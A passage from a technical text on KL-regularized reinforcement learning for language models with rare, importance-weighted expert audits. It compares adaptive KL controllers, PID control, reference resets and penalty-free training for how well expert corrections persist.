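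A policy can greatly increase its average reward with little KL by slightly raising the probability of an extreme reward. Suppose an expert's scores normally lie between −1 and 1, but an error in the scoring form records 10,000 for one odd kind of response. The reference model gives this response once in a million times. A policy that gives it once in a thousand times raises its average reward by about 10, while its KL from the reference is only 0.006 nats. With β = 0.5, the penalty is 0.003, and no reasonable coefficient would make it large enough to prevent this.

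The policy cannot exploit a scaled audit reward of 100 that arrives 1% of the time, although it looks similar. The proof in Kwa and colleagues uses each response's average reward, which for a scaled audit is the expert's score. If the expert's scores lie between −1 and 1, so do the averages, however small q is. To benefit from the extreme values, a policy would have to make audits more frequent, but each audit depends on an independent coin flip made after the response is complete. Selecting audits this way adds noise to the gradient but no new incentive. This would change if the policy could predict or influence which responses the expert reads.

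The expert's errors can depend on the response. If an expert always overrates a certain style, random selection does not average out the error. The effect is limited if such errors are bounded, but if the expert estimates something open-ended, such as the financial damage from a security flaw, a few wildly wrong estimates could dominate training.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two learned reward models and found little sign of them. In one model, they searched for token sequences with the highest possible reward. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take 13 nats of KL and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are for learned models, and human experts may make different errors. Kwa and colleagues also think that holding KL at a fixed target probably leads to poor outcomes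 when errors are heavy-tailed, because a policy already at the target can still raise its reward by making the errors more extreme and letting quality fall.

Bounding the reward prevents the problem, but the program has to apply the bound before it divides by q. If it first limits the expert's score to between −1 and 1, a mistaken score of 10,000 becomes 1 before the division, and an ordinary score keeps its full weight. If it divides first and then applies a limit of 10, every audited score of −1 counts as −10 instead of −100, a tenth of its proper weight.

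## Using an adaptive controller and seeing how it reacts to audits

An adaptive KL controller lets a developer choose a target KL between the policy and the reference instead of a fixed β. The controller raises β when the measured KL is above the target and lowers it when the KL is below. When audits are rare, β depends on how the policy moved after each one, which can change how long a correction lasts.

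### Two rules that measure different distances

The older rule comes from the paper that introduced PPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, offered a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping. After each update they computed d, the KL divergence between the policy before the update and the policy after it, and adjusted β for the next one:

if d < target/1.5, halve β

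if d > 1.5 × target, double β

They chose 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and found that the results were not very sensitive to them. The starting value of β also mattered little, because the rule soon corrected it. They adjusted β because one value rarely suits different problems, or even different stages of the same problem.

Their own results only modestly supported the rule. They tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The best adaptive setting averaged 0.74, compared with 0.72 for the best fixed β and 0.82 for clipping. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) still uses the rule, with a target of 0.02 nats and β kept between 0.01 and 5.

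Because d compares consecutive policies, this penalty limits the size of each update but does not pull the policy back to its starting checkpoint. It works poorly when audits are rare. In the two-response example with a learning rate of 1, an update without an audit moves the policy by about 0.00002 nats near the optimum, while an audited bad answer moves it by about 0.02 nats. With a target of 0.01, β doubles after an audited bad answer and then halves after each of the roughly 47 updates before the next one. By then β is at its lower bound, so the penalty hardly restrains the one large update it might have been useful for.

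Ziegler and colleagues used a gentler rule and measured the KL divergence from the policy to the frozen reference:

e = (KL − target)/target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β (1 + 0.1 e)

The factor 0.1 is the controller's *gain*. Since e never exceeds 0.2, β changes by at most 2% per update, and doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

Descriptions of this controller sometimes confuse it with the 2017 rule. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a guide to OpenAI's original code, says the controller uses the divergence between the current policy and the previous one. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* documentation correctly says it uses the divergence between the newest policy and the initial one. A program that logs both quantities can easily pass the wrong one to the controller. With a target of 6 nats, the divergence between consecutive policies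 would always be far below the target, so β would fall by 2% per update until the penalty was gone.

### What Ziegler and colleagues wanted from a controller

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made it hard to tell whether one method was better or had just moved further from the reference. The adaptive controller made runs comparable by holding them all at the same KL.

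Ziegler and colleagues first tested their training method where they knew the true reward. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters read an excerpt from a book and wrote 24 more tokens. The reward was the log-odds that the text was positive, according to a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The controller had a KL target of 8 nats, and they ran each setting with five seeds. In some runs the policy received this reward directly. In others, a simulated labeller used it to pick the most positive of several continuations, and they trained a reward model on those choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the policy did nearly as well as with direct access.

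Because they knew the reward, they could also estimate the best possible policy at each KL by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, the trained policies were still well short of the best reward available at the same KL, though longer training closed most of the gap. So a policy at its target KL may still be far from optimal, because some of its divergence comes from changes that earn no reward.

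With human labels, "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" sets the controller's KL target at 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 for positive text. For summarization, it fixes β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts instead of using the controller.

### The library version and the return to a fixed β

Most libraries write the rule with a *horizon* in place of the gain:

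new β = β (1 + e n/horizon)

Here n is the number of steps since the last adjustment. According to Hugging Face's 2023 guide, the original code for the style tasks started β at 0.15, with a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000. The batch size was 1,024, so if n counts responses, the gain is 1,024/10,000, or about 0.1, which matches the paper.

The same defaults give a much slower controller with a smaller batch. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation shows that version 0.11.0 of its training library, TRL, turned the controller on by default, with an initial β of 0.2, a target of 6, a horizon of 10,000 and a batch size of 128. If n again counts responses, the gain is 0.0128, so β changes by at most 0.26% per update and needs 271 updates to double. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* describes n as the number of training steps taken. A developer who read this as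 optimizer steps and passed 1 would get a gain of 0.0001, and β would barely change.

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) adopted the controller for RL4LMs, a library covering translation, summarization, dialogue and other tasks, and applied the KL penalty to each token. The code keeps the gain at 0.1 and leaves β fixed unless the developer sets a target.

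Practitioners have since moved back to fixed coefficients. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes the modern choice as a small static β or, in many recipes for training reasoning models, no KL term. TRL's developers deleted the adaptive controller when they rewrote the library, and Hugging Face's current *PPO Trainer* documentation lists a single coefficient with a default of 0.05. verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* documentation still lists both fixed and adaptive controllers, but the KL penalty in the reward is off by default.

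Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, were trained without a KL penalty toward a reference model. When his own group trained agents to use a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero. He argues that long runs with many tool calls fail mainly because the trained policy drifts from the one that generated the samples, and that a penalty tied to the initial model does not address this drift.

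### How an audit reaches the controller

The controller update in OpenDILab's code takes two inputs, the current KL and a step count, so a scaled audit reward of 100 doesn't enter the formula. An audit affects β only if it moves the policy far enough to change the measured KL, and that change can appear in the next batch at the earliest.

The controller responds the same way to a correct verdict, a mistaken one, and a change caused by some other reward. If an audit moves the policy back towards the reference because the expert has rejected something training introduced, KL falls and the controller lowers β.

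Some controllers do use the reward to adjust the KL coefficient. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model on a signal extracted from how reinforcement learning changed its teacher. The scale of that signal is unknown in advance, so the method adjusts the coefficient according to the sign of the batch's average reward. This works because the signal covers every token. With 1% audits, the expert's average reward would be exactly zero in most batches, so its sign couldn't guide the adjustment.

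### Clipping the error lowers β when KL is on target

Measured KL varies from batch to batch, and the clip treats large and small deviations unequally. Suppose that 95% of batches give a KL of 5 nats and 5% give 25. The mean is 6, equal to the target. An ordinary batch has an error of −0.167. A batch at 25 nats has an error of 3.17, which the clip cuts to 0.2. The average error is

0.95 × (−0.167) + 0.05 × 0.2 = −0.148

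and β falls by about 1.5% per update, halving in 46 updates, although the mean KL is on target.

The KL coefficient stops falling when the measured KL on ordinary batches reaches about 5.94 nats. If the high readings stay at 25, the mean is then 6.9 nats, 15% over the target. The controller keeps typical batches near the target and barely responds to the rare extreme ones. This weakens the penalty, which helps corrections last but also lets the policy drift further than the developer intended.

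The KL estimator can produce such readings even when the policy is not changing. Once the probability of the bad answer in the two-response example has fallen to 0.1%, k3 is far too low in about 90% of batches of 100 and far too high in the rest. If the true KL equals the target, the controller clips both kinds of error to the same size, so the more frequent low readings lower β by about 1.6% per update on average. k1 stays close to the true value, so it is the better input for a controller.

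Removing the clip removes the bias but lets a single batch change β much more. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters, multiplies β by exp(α(KL − target)) and keeps it within fixed bounds. The constant α sets the speed of adjustment. If α is set to match a gain of 0.1 at a target of 6 nats, the effects of the 5 and 25 nat readings on β cancel exactly over time, but a single reading of 25 raises β by 37%.

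### β rises during the steps without an audit

A controller that changes β by at most 2% per update responds late. Suppose an audited update pushes KL above 1.2 times the target, and KL stays there for 48 updates, the average gap between audited faults in the earlier example. The error stays at its upper limit, and β grows by a factor of 1.02^48, or about 2.6. The expert provides no new signal during this time, so the stronger penalty acts on a correction that nothing is reinforcing.

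In the two-response example, the effect is slightly smaller because the growing penalty brings KL back to the target sooner. The learning rate here is 1, the target is 0.124 nats (the KL at the optimum for β = 0.5), and the controller receives the exact KL. An audited bad answer cuts the bad-answer rate from 3.3% to 0.7% and raises KL to 0.19 nats, about 1.5 times the target. β then rises for about 46 updates, until the bad-answer rate is back at 3.3%. With β fixed at 0.5, the rate took about 75 updates to return to 3.3%.

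β has by now reached about 1.2, and at that value the reward and the penalty balance at a bad-answer rate of about 10%. The policy keeps moving towards the reference, more than twice as fast as it would with β at 0.5, and only once KL is below the target does the controller begin to lower β. If the next audited fault comes late, the run spends a long time with more bad answers than the fixed coefficient would have allowed.

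Control engineers know this behaviour well. Ziegler and colleagues called their rule a proportional controller because each change in log β is proportional to the error. But the changes accumulate, so log β is a sum of past errors, which engineers call *integral control*. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, studied the same structure in simulated robots that had to keep collisions with hazards below a limit. The penalty on collisions rose when the robots exceeded the limit and fell when they were under it. Collisions and penalty oscillated throughout training, with the penalty lagging by a quarter of a cycle.

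A large jump in KL can also end before a slow controller has raised β much. When Hugging Face reproduced the OpenAI style experiments with a target of 6 nats, KL reached 17.5 in one run of the largest GPT-2 model. This happened because of a small difference between two versions of the Adam optimizer, which made one take much bigger steps early in training. A single batch at 17.5 nats raises β by no more than 2%.

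### When β and displacement rise together

The penalty's pull on a correction is proportional to β times the correction's displacement from the reference in log-odds. If β varies, the average of this product can differ from the product of the averages. Suppose that half the time β is 0.3 and the displacement is 1, and the other half β is 0.7 and the displacement is 3. On average β is 0.5 and the displacement is 2, which suggests a pull of 1.0. The actual average is (0.3 + 2.1)/2, or 1.2. (Both the reward and the pull also contain the factor p(1 − p), which is left out here.)

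The difference is the covariance between β and the displacement. It is positive when β is high while the policy is far from the reference, as it would be under a rule that set β directly from the current KL. Such a run would resist corrections more than its average β suggests.

With the controller of Ziegler and colleagues, the lag mostly removes this effect. β is still low just after an audit, when the displacement is largest, and it peaks as the policy returns to the target. In a long, steady run, the covariance between log β and the clipped error e is close to zero. Each update adds 0.1e to log β, which changes (log β)² by 0.2e log β plus a very small term. Neither log β nor its square has a trend in such a run, so the average of e is zero and the average of e log β is nearly zero. The displacement differs from the clipped error, so some covariance between it and log β can remain. This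 covariance may even be negative, because the clip limits the error when the displacement is largest.

In either case, the proof that scaled audits leave the optimum unchanged no longer applies, because it requires a constant β. Knowing the average β is not enough to calculate where a run will settle.

### A narrow correction and drift elsewhere

The delay above matters only if a correction noticeably changes the measured KL, which is averaged over all the prompts in a batch. Suppose the two-response question makes up 1% of prompts. Correcting it adds 0.124 nats on those prompts, which raises the batch average by 0.00124 nats. With a target of 6 nats, this change is far below the noise, so β will not react when the correction is made or lost.

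However, the same β applies to every prompt, so if a reward for style pushes KL above the target on the other 99% of prompts, the controller also raises β on the prompts that the narrow correction targets. If β goes from 0.5 to 1, the balance point for the correction moves from 3.3% bad answers to 8.4%, even though the correction contributed almost nothing to the rise in KL. A narrow correction is more likely to be weakened this way than by the delayed response to the audit itself.

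A large scaled reward can also cause the drift. A language model shares its parameters across prompts, so an audited update meant to suppress one bad answer may change responses to many unrelated questions. KL then jumps across the whole batch, β rises over the following updates, and the stronger penalty pulls back both the useful change and the side effects. The useful change is more easily lost if it is reinforced only by rare audits, while other rewards apply in every batch.

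### A price or a budget

With a fixed β, the objective subtracts β units of reward for each nat of divergence, so the optimal policy diverges as far as the reward justifies. With a target KL, the controller adjusts β until the policy's divergence reaches the target.

The size of the expert's reward then no longer affects the final policy. In the two-response example, a target of 0.124 nats allows a bad-answer rate of 3.3%. The controller has to find a β of 0.5 if the expert scores the bad answer −1 and a β of 5 if the expert scores it −10, but the policy ends in the same place. Stooke and colleagues make the general point that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy within a fixed limit unchanged and multiplies the required penalty by the same constant.

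They also showed that this adjustment takes time. In one of their environments, multiplying the reward by 10 slowed the controller as if its settings had been divided by 10, and the penalty was still adjusting when the run ended. Their remedy scales the penalty's gradient to the size of the reward's gradient. But if audits are rare and the expert is the only source of reward, the reward gradient is zero in every batch without an audit, so the penalty would vanish in those batches and return at full size in the batches with one.

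The budget also cancels the effect of dividing by q. If the expert is the only source of reward, a developer who forgets to scale the audit rewards by 100 gets the same final policy, with a β 100 times smaller. With a second source, such as a test suite that scores every response, the scaling still matters because it determines how the divergence is split between satisfying the expert and passing tests.

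A target that is too low limits how far the policy can be corrected, whatever score the expert gives. At 0.05 nats, the policy in the example still gives the bad answer 8.5% of the time, even if the expert considers it catastrophic. A target that is too high removes the penalty. Eliminating the bad answer takes only 0.223 nats, so the policy won't reach a target of 6 unless something else moves it. β then falls by 2% per update and drops below a thousandth of its starting value in about 350 updates. The common default of 6 was chosen for continuations of 24 tokens, so there is no particular reason to use it for a one-word answer or a 5,000-token chain of reasoning.

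If the audits stop, an adaptive controller can preserve corrections better than a fixed β, which slowly returns the policy to the reference. With a controller, KL falls below the target as the policy starts to return, so the controller lowers β. In the two-response example, with a learning rate of 0.01, a target of 0.124 nats and β starting at 0.5, the bad-answer rate would rise from 3.3% to only about 3.6% before the penalty faded away. At a learning rate of 1, the policy moves back much faster than the controller can lower β, and most of the correction is lost. If another reward changes the rest of the policy enough to keep KL at the target, β does not fall, and the uncorrected answer returns as it would under a fixed β.

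### Smoothing, lower gain and bounds

Averaging the KL readings before clipping them removes most of the bias from noise. A common method gives the newest reading a weight of 0.1 and the previous running average a weight of 0.9. For the batches with readings of 5 and 25 nats, this average cuts the standard deviation from 4.4 to 1.0. Most smoothed readings then fall between 4.8 and 7.2, the range where the clip has no effect if the target is 6. However, the controller then responds to conditions about ten updates old.

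The most direct evidence for smoothing comes from a different kind of training, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Its loss also contains a coefficient β. *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) adjusts β with two loops. The fast loop raises β for batches in which the model is uncertain. The slow loop calculates relative error from a smoothed KL and multiplies a base value by exp(0.01 × relative error). It ignores errors under 10% and keeps the base value between 0.05 and 2.

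With both loops, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model beat the version with a fixed β in 86% of comparisons. Removing smoothing lowered that win rate to 78%, removing either the fast loop or the bounds lowered it to about 80%, and removing the 10% tolerance made almost no difference.

This is weak evidence about runs with expert audits. Chai trained on about 300 pairs for 120 steps with a single seed, and two language models judged the results, often disagreeing on close cases. The data contained no rare rewards. The slow loop may not have reduced drift by raising β, since the paper attributes excessive drift to high values of β.

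Lowering the gain makes the delayed rise in β much smaller. With a gain of 0.01, 48 updates at the largest possible error raise β by 10% instead of 160%. But a lower gain only slows the effect of the clipping bias and doesn't remove it. In the example with readings of 5 and 25 nats, β would still halve, after about 460 updates instead of 46. Smoothing and a lower gain fix different faults, so a run with rare audits probably needs both.

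Narrow bounds on β limit the damage from either fault. To keep the bad-answer rate in the two-response example between 1% and 5%, β must stay between 0.31 and 0.64. Published ranges are much wider. Chai's upper bound of 2 would allow 13% bad answers if used as the KL coefficient in this example. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a vision-language agent, lets β range from 0.001 to 100, and at 100 the penalty would hold the policy almost exactly at the reference. Ranges this wide prevent numerical failure but do little to preserve a correction.

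### PID control

Engineers often improve an integral controller by adding two terms: one proportional to the current error and one to its rate of change. The combination is called PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative. Stooke and colleagues set their penalty to

λ = K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂

where Δ is the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit, I is the running sum of Δ, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost. They set λ to zero if the result is negative, and ignore decreases in cost when they compute ∂.

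The proportional term damped the oscillations. In a task where a four-legged robot had to press buttons while avoiding hazards, cost oscillated around the limit with integral control alone. Adding the proportional term kept cost close to the limit at all four limits tested. It also made the results less sensitive to K_I. The derivative term prevented cost from overshooting at the start.

Increasing the gain of the integral controller also removed the oscillations, but the penalty then jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, and the robots learned less and earned less reward. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms to keep noise from causing similar jumps.

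A later paper, *Saute RL* (2022), reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary control of the penalty, even after considerable tuning. In a simulated car task, both earned a reward of 2.91, and the average safety cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without. The worst 1% of episodes were worse with PID. The earlier paper found more benefit from PID, perhaps partly because it used a different underlying algorithm.

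The tasks in Stooke and colleagues resemble rare audits in that robots got a small reward for moving towards a goal and a large one for reaching it. But a faster controller can be worse than a slow one for expert corrections. A sudden rise in collisions is always unwelcome, whereas a sudden rise in KL just after an audited update may be the correction itself, and a derivative term would raise β at that moment. The proportional term makes β high whenever KL is high, so it brings back the positive covariance that the lag of an integral controller mostly avoids.

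The name PID also covers rules that behave differently. *Pixelis* holds KL per token between 0.10 and 0.20 nats with the rule

new β = β [1 + 0.30 e + 0.05 I + 0.10 (change in e)]

where e is the smoothed KL minus 0.15, and I is its running sum, limited to between −5 and 5. Because each update multiplies the previous β, the terms accumulate. The one labelled proportional acts on log β as an integral term, the one labelled derivative acts as a proportional term, and the one labelled integral becomes a sum of sums, which adds further lag.

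That last term can become very strong. If KL stays at 0.20 for 48 updates, I reaches 2.4 and β grows about 33-fold, compared with at most 2.6-fold under the controller of Ziegler and colleagues. *Pixelis* sets these gains to keep overshoot under 10% in its own runs, where rewards were frequent enough for KL to return to the target quickly. A developer who used the same gains in a run with a long gap between audits could lose a correction before the next audit.

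### Freezing β after a pilot run

A developer can also use the controller only to choose a fixed β. In a short pilot run, the controller adjusts β until KL settles near the target. The developer then takes the geometric mean of β over the last part of the pilot and starts the main run from the original checkpoint with β fixed at that value. Audits in the main run can't change β, so the proof for a fixed β applies again. The argument for fixing β rests on that proof, not on an experiment with audited language models.

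The pilot needs the same prompts, audit probability, reward scale and KL estimator as the main run, since each affects the β the controller reaches. It also must be long enough to include many audited faults. At one every 48 updates, a pilot of 500 updates would contain about ten, and β would still depend heavily on when they occurred.

Freezing β may again leave different seeds at different KL divergences, the problem that led Ziegler and colleagues to use a controller. The main run may also exceed the KL target. In Ziegler and colleagues' mock-sentiment runs, policies at a given KL still fell short of the best reward, so a pilot can settle on a β that holds KL at the target only while training is incomplete.

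The β from the pilot should therefore be compared with the β that the target failure rate requires. If β settles at 1.2 in the pilot, but reducing bad answers from 20% to 1% takes a β of 0.31, the KL target is too low for that correction. Raising the target or fixing β at 0.31 would help, but only fixing β ties the penalty directly to the result the expert wants.

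## Changing the penalty so that corrections last

Adjusting β changes only how strongly the penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model. A developer can also apply the penalty to fewer responses, use a newer reference model, or replace the penalty with another limit on the policy. These changes affect how long a correction lasts between audits, and most also change the policy that training converges to.

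### Penalizing only the audited responses

Corrections fade between audits because the penalty covers every response while the expert's reward covers only a few. The program can give both the same coverage by multiplying the whole net reward by the audit indicator over q:

m · ( r(y) − βℓ(y) ) / q

An unaudited response now receives zero. Averaged over the audit draws, the expression is still r(y) − βℓ(y), so the objective and its expected gradient do not change. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, the optimal policy still gives bad answers 3.3% of the time. But a batch without an audit no longer moves the policy. With 64 responses per batch and a 1% audit rate, 53% of batches have no audit.

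Subtracting the average net reward, estimated from earlier audits, before multiplying by m/q helps corrections last. At the optimum, every response has the same net reward (−0.095 in the example), so after the subtraction even an audited response contributes nothing to the update. The policy therefore stays there instead of repeating the earlier cycle of correction and drift.

The change also protects against clipping, which otherwise shrinks the expert's reward but not the penalty. With the change, clipping acts on the reward and penalty as a single number. After the program subtracts the average, audited good and bad answers both push the policy towards the optimum, so clipping slows training without moving the balance point.

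Applying the penalty to 1% of responses at 100 times the size makes it noisier. For the earlier 500-token response with β = 0.05, the penalty's variance rises from about 0.05 to about 5, even after subtracting the average. If a fifth of responses contain the fault, the scaled audit reward has a variance of about 20, so the extra noise matters little. If one response in 2,000 contains it, the audit reward's variance is only 0.05, and the penalty becomes by far the largest source of noise. The method therefore suits common faults that depend on a few tokens better than rare faults in long answers.

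Large penalty updates can also overshoot. In the example, an audited bad answer closes a share

ηβ(1 − p)² / (qB)

of the gap between the current log-odds and the optimum. At a learning rate η of 1 and a batch size B of 64, the share is 0.73. Above 1 the policy jumps past the optimum, and above 2 it lands further away than it started. Auditing one response in 1,000 with the same settings would give 7.3, so the developer would need a learning rate about ten times lower or a batch about ten times larger. The natural-gradient equation of Rad and colleagues, in which the pull on the log-odds is β times the displacement, has a similar limit. There a scaled penalty step closes a share ηβ/q of the distance to the reference, however rare the bad answer is.

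If the expert is the only source of reward, this method reduces to ordinary KL-regularized training on the audited responses, because unaudited ones contribute nothing. The factor 1/q only rescales the learning rate. The developer can collect audited responses until they fill a batch, and they won't go stale because the policy doesn't change in the meantime. The reference model has to process only the audited responses.

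The method is less attractive when there is a second reward, such as a test suite that grades every response. The test reward would push the policy in every batch, with no penalty to restrain it until the next audit. A compromise is to apply part of β to every response and the rest, scaled by 1/q, only to audited ones. The average penalty is the same however β is split.

Some training recipes accidentally restrict the penalty. A common filter discards groups of responses that all have the same reward, because they provide no reward gradient, and refills the batch with other groups. If the expert provides the only reward and the KL penalty is in the loss, the filter discards the penalty for nearly every group without scaling up the penalty on the groups that remain. In the two-response example, with groups of eight, a 1% audit rate and no division by the standard deviation, the penalty keeps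 only 1–2% of its intended strength relative to the expert's reward. Corrections would last well in such a run, but only because the penalty is almost gone.

All these figures come from a policy with one parameter. A language model shares parameters across many decisions, so the learning-rate limit in particular is worth finding in a small trial run.

### Resetting the reference policy

A *reference reset* replaces the frozen reference with a recent copy of the policy. The penalty falls to zero, then grows again as training moves the policy away from the copy. The best-known version is Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), which periodically resets the reference and clears the optimizer's state at the same time. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ProRL's developers were responding to runs that stalled after a few hundred steps, which they blamed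 on a KL term that had grown until it dominated the objective.

*Scaling Up RL*, a 2025 NVIDIA report by Liu, Diao and colleagues, describes the technique in detail. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, in eight successive runs that took about 16,000 GPU hours. The loss included the k3 estimator of KL, with a coefficient of 0.0001. They reset when validation scores fell or stopped improving, or when KL spiked, rather than on a fixed schedule.

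The first run ended with falling scores. After a reset, a second run with the same settings improved again. When the first run continued without a reset, its score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. Over the whole process, the model gained 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the new reference, because later runs also changed the training data, the reward, the number of responses per prompt and the context length. More importantly, every reset also cleared the optimizer state, and *Scaling Up RL* does not test the two changes separately. A KL coefficient of 0.0001 should hardly restrain the policy, because with k3 in the loss, the penalty on a token acts like a reward of one unit only if the token has become about 10,000 times less likely than under the reference. A few such tokens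 could disturb a long run, but clearing the optimizer state may have helped as much as changing the reference.

### How resets change the optimum

Each reset moves the optimum. Before the first reset, training reaches the policy π_ref(y) exp(r/β), up to a constant. If that policy becomes the reference, the next optimum is that policy multiplied by exp(r/β) again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that after k rounds of training the optimum is the same as for a single round with coefficient β/k.

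In the two-response example, every round lowers the log-odds of the bad answer by another 2. The last column gives the rates for k3 in the loss, which has a different optimum and does not follow the β/k rule.

| Resets so far | Bad-answer rate at the optimum | Equivalent fixed β | Rate with k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 0.5 | 7.0% |
| 1 | 0.46% | 0.25 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.17 | 0.8% |

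With resets, β limits how far the policy can move in one round, so the final failure rate depends on both β and the number of rounds. Resets also let evidence from repeated verdicts accumulate, which a fixed reference does not. In the example, each new round of audits adds evidence worth odds of about 7 to 1.

Resets worked better than lowering β when Ackermann and colleagues compared them on summaries of Reddit posts, even though both can give the same optimum. The researchers trained against a learned reward model and judged the results with a stronger one. Resets every 200 steps raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62% to 78%, and no fixed β did as well. A schedule that lowered β to match the optimum of the resets in each round did better than a fixed β but worse than resets.

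They suggest that long training against each reference leads the policy to regions where the reward model is more accurate. Part of the gap may come from the form of the penalty. They put the penalty in the loss, where GRPO programs normally use k3, and with k3 the two methods have different optima. In the two-response example, one reset gives 2.4% bad answers and halving β gives 4.1%.

The advantage also varied between models. On the same task, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored about the same without resets (82.5%) as with them (82.0%). On general instructions, resets and an ordinary penalty gave similar results for two smaller Qwen2.5 models, and the ordinary penalty scored higher on the 3-billion-parameter one, 52.8% to 49.2%. If resets help by keeping a learned reward model accurate, they are less necessary when an expert reads the actual responses.

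### What a reset makes permanent

A reset also preserves any faults the audits have missed. Suppose a flaw in a test suite has raised the rate of some fault from 1% of answers to 20%, and the developer then repairs the test suite. A penalty towards the original model would gradually bring the rate back to 1%, even if the expert never noticed the fault. After a reset, the same penalty would hold the rate at 20%.

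Low audit rates make it easy to miss a fault. Over 200 updates of 64 responses each, an expert who audits 1% of responses reads 128. A fault that appears in 1% of responses has a 28% chance of being absent from all 128. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 audits, or nearly 470 updates.

The timing of a reset also matters, because a reset preserves the policy as it is at that moment. With a learning rate of 1, the bad-answer rate in the example can be 0.7% just after an audited fault, and a reset then puts the next optimum at 0.1%. After a long gap the rate can be 10%, and a reset then puts the next optimum at 1.5%. *Scaling Up RL* uses falling scores and a jump in KL to trigger resets, but these are poor signals for this purpose because they appear when something may have gone wrong. It would be safer to choose an earlier checkpoint, have the expert audit a fresh sample of its answers,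 and make it the reference only if it passes.

A program that stores log-ratios along with old responses has to recompute them against the new reference after a reset, because the reset makes the stored values wrong. This could apply to a system like the one *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) describes, in which some machines generate responses while another trains on a buffer of stored ones.

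### A reference that moves slowly

The reference can be a running average of the policy's weights, so that it moves gradually instead of jumping. After every update, the program keeps most of the old average and mixes in a little of the new policy. Zhang and Ba's search-agent runs, described earlier, improved when they used such an average, although every response in those runs had a reward.

Suppose that in the two-response example, the reference closes 0.5% of its gap to the policy at each update. The policy's log-odds of giving the bad answer can fall up to 2 below the reference's before the penalty balances the expert's reward. While the gap stays at 2, both log-odds fall by 0.01 per update, the same average speed as with one reset every 200 updates. The bad-answer rate never settles above zero, but it falls more and more slowly because the expert catches fewer bad answers.

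If the audits stop, the policy drifts back while the reference moves towards it, and they meet in between. If the policy starts at 3.3% bad answers and the reference at its original 20%, then with a learning rate of 1 they meet at about 16%, so most of the correction is lost. With a learning rate of 0.01, the policy moves back much more slowly than the reference moves towards it, and they meet at about 3.5%.

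A moving average doesn't depend on a single snapshot happening to be good, but it absorbs faults without anyone deciding to accept them. At 0.5% per update, it takes on half of a new fault in about 140 updates. The expert would read about 90 responses in that time, probably too few to notice a fault that affects 1% of them. A slower average gives the expert more time, but the penalty also pulls against real corrections for longer.

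### Training without a reference penalty

Many developers have removed the penalty, and DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, is the usual precedent. *Scaling Up RL* summarizes the argument that a model learning to reason at length naturally moves far from where it started, so holding it back makes little sense. Liu, Diao and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to raw pretrained models. Their model could already reason well, and without a penalty the variety of its outputs collapsed early in training.

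Large laboratories have followed DAPO, as the earlier examples of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 show. Lambert quotes the GLM-5 developers as saying they did so "to accelerate RL improvement". *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which presents a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference did not both fit in the memory of its two GPUs.

In the terminal-agent runs mentioned earlier, from *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The 9-billion-parameter model solved 33% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks, but runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. *Tmax* gives no figures for the penalty's effect, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. Larger groups of responses and more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer stabilized training without lowering the reward.

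Setting β = 0 removes the penalty and, as Dymetman points out, leaves nothing in the objective about the original model. In the two-response example, the optimal policy then never gives a bad answer, and no KL-only step can undo a correction. But nothing in the objective favours keeping several good answers, or keeping abilities that the rewards don't measure.

Training may preserve much of this anyway. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy fixed examples. At similar performance on a new task, models trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less. Forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on the new task. Lambert notes that this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning tended to find the policies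 closest to the original model among those that solve the task.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the source of the data. A policy that learns from its own samples can only make its existing responses more or less likely, whereas a fixed set of examples may come from any distribution. In the two-response example, the closest policy that never gives the bad answer keeps all the good answers in their original proportions, and its KL is 0.223 nats. On their account, training without a penalty should end up near that policy.

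With rare audits, the policy may end up further from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues describe a tendency in the general direction of training, and scaled audit rewards add large random steps to that direction. Without a penalty, a chance shift between two equally good answers stays until another audit happens to cancel it.

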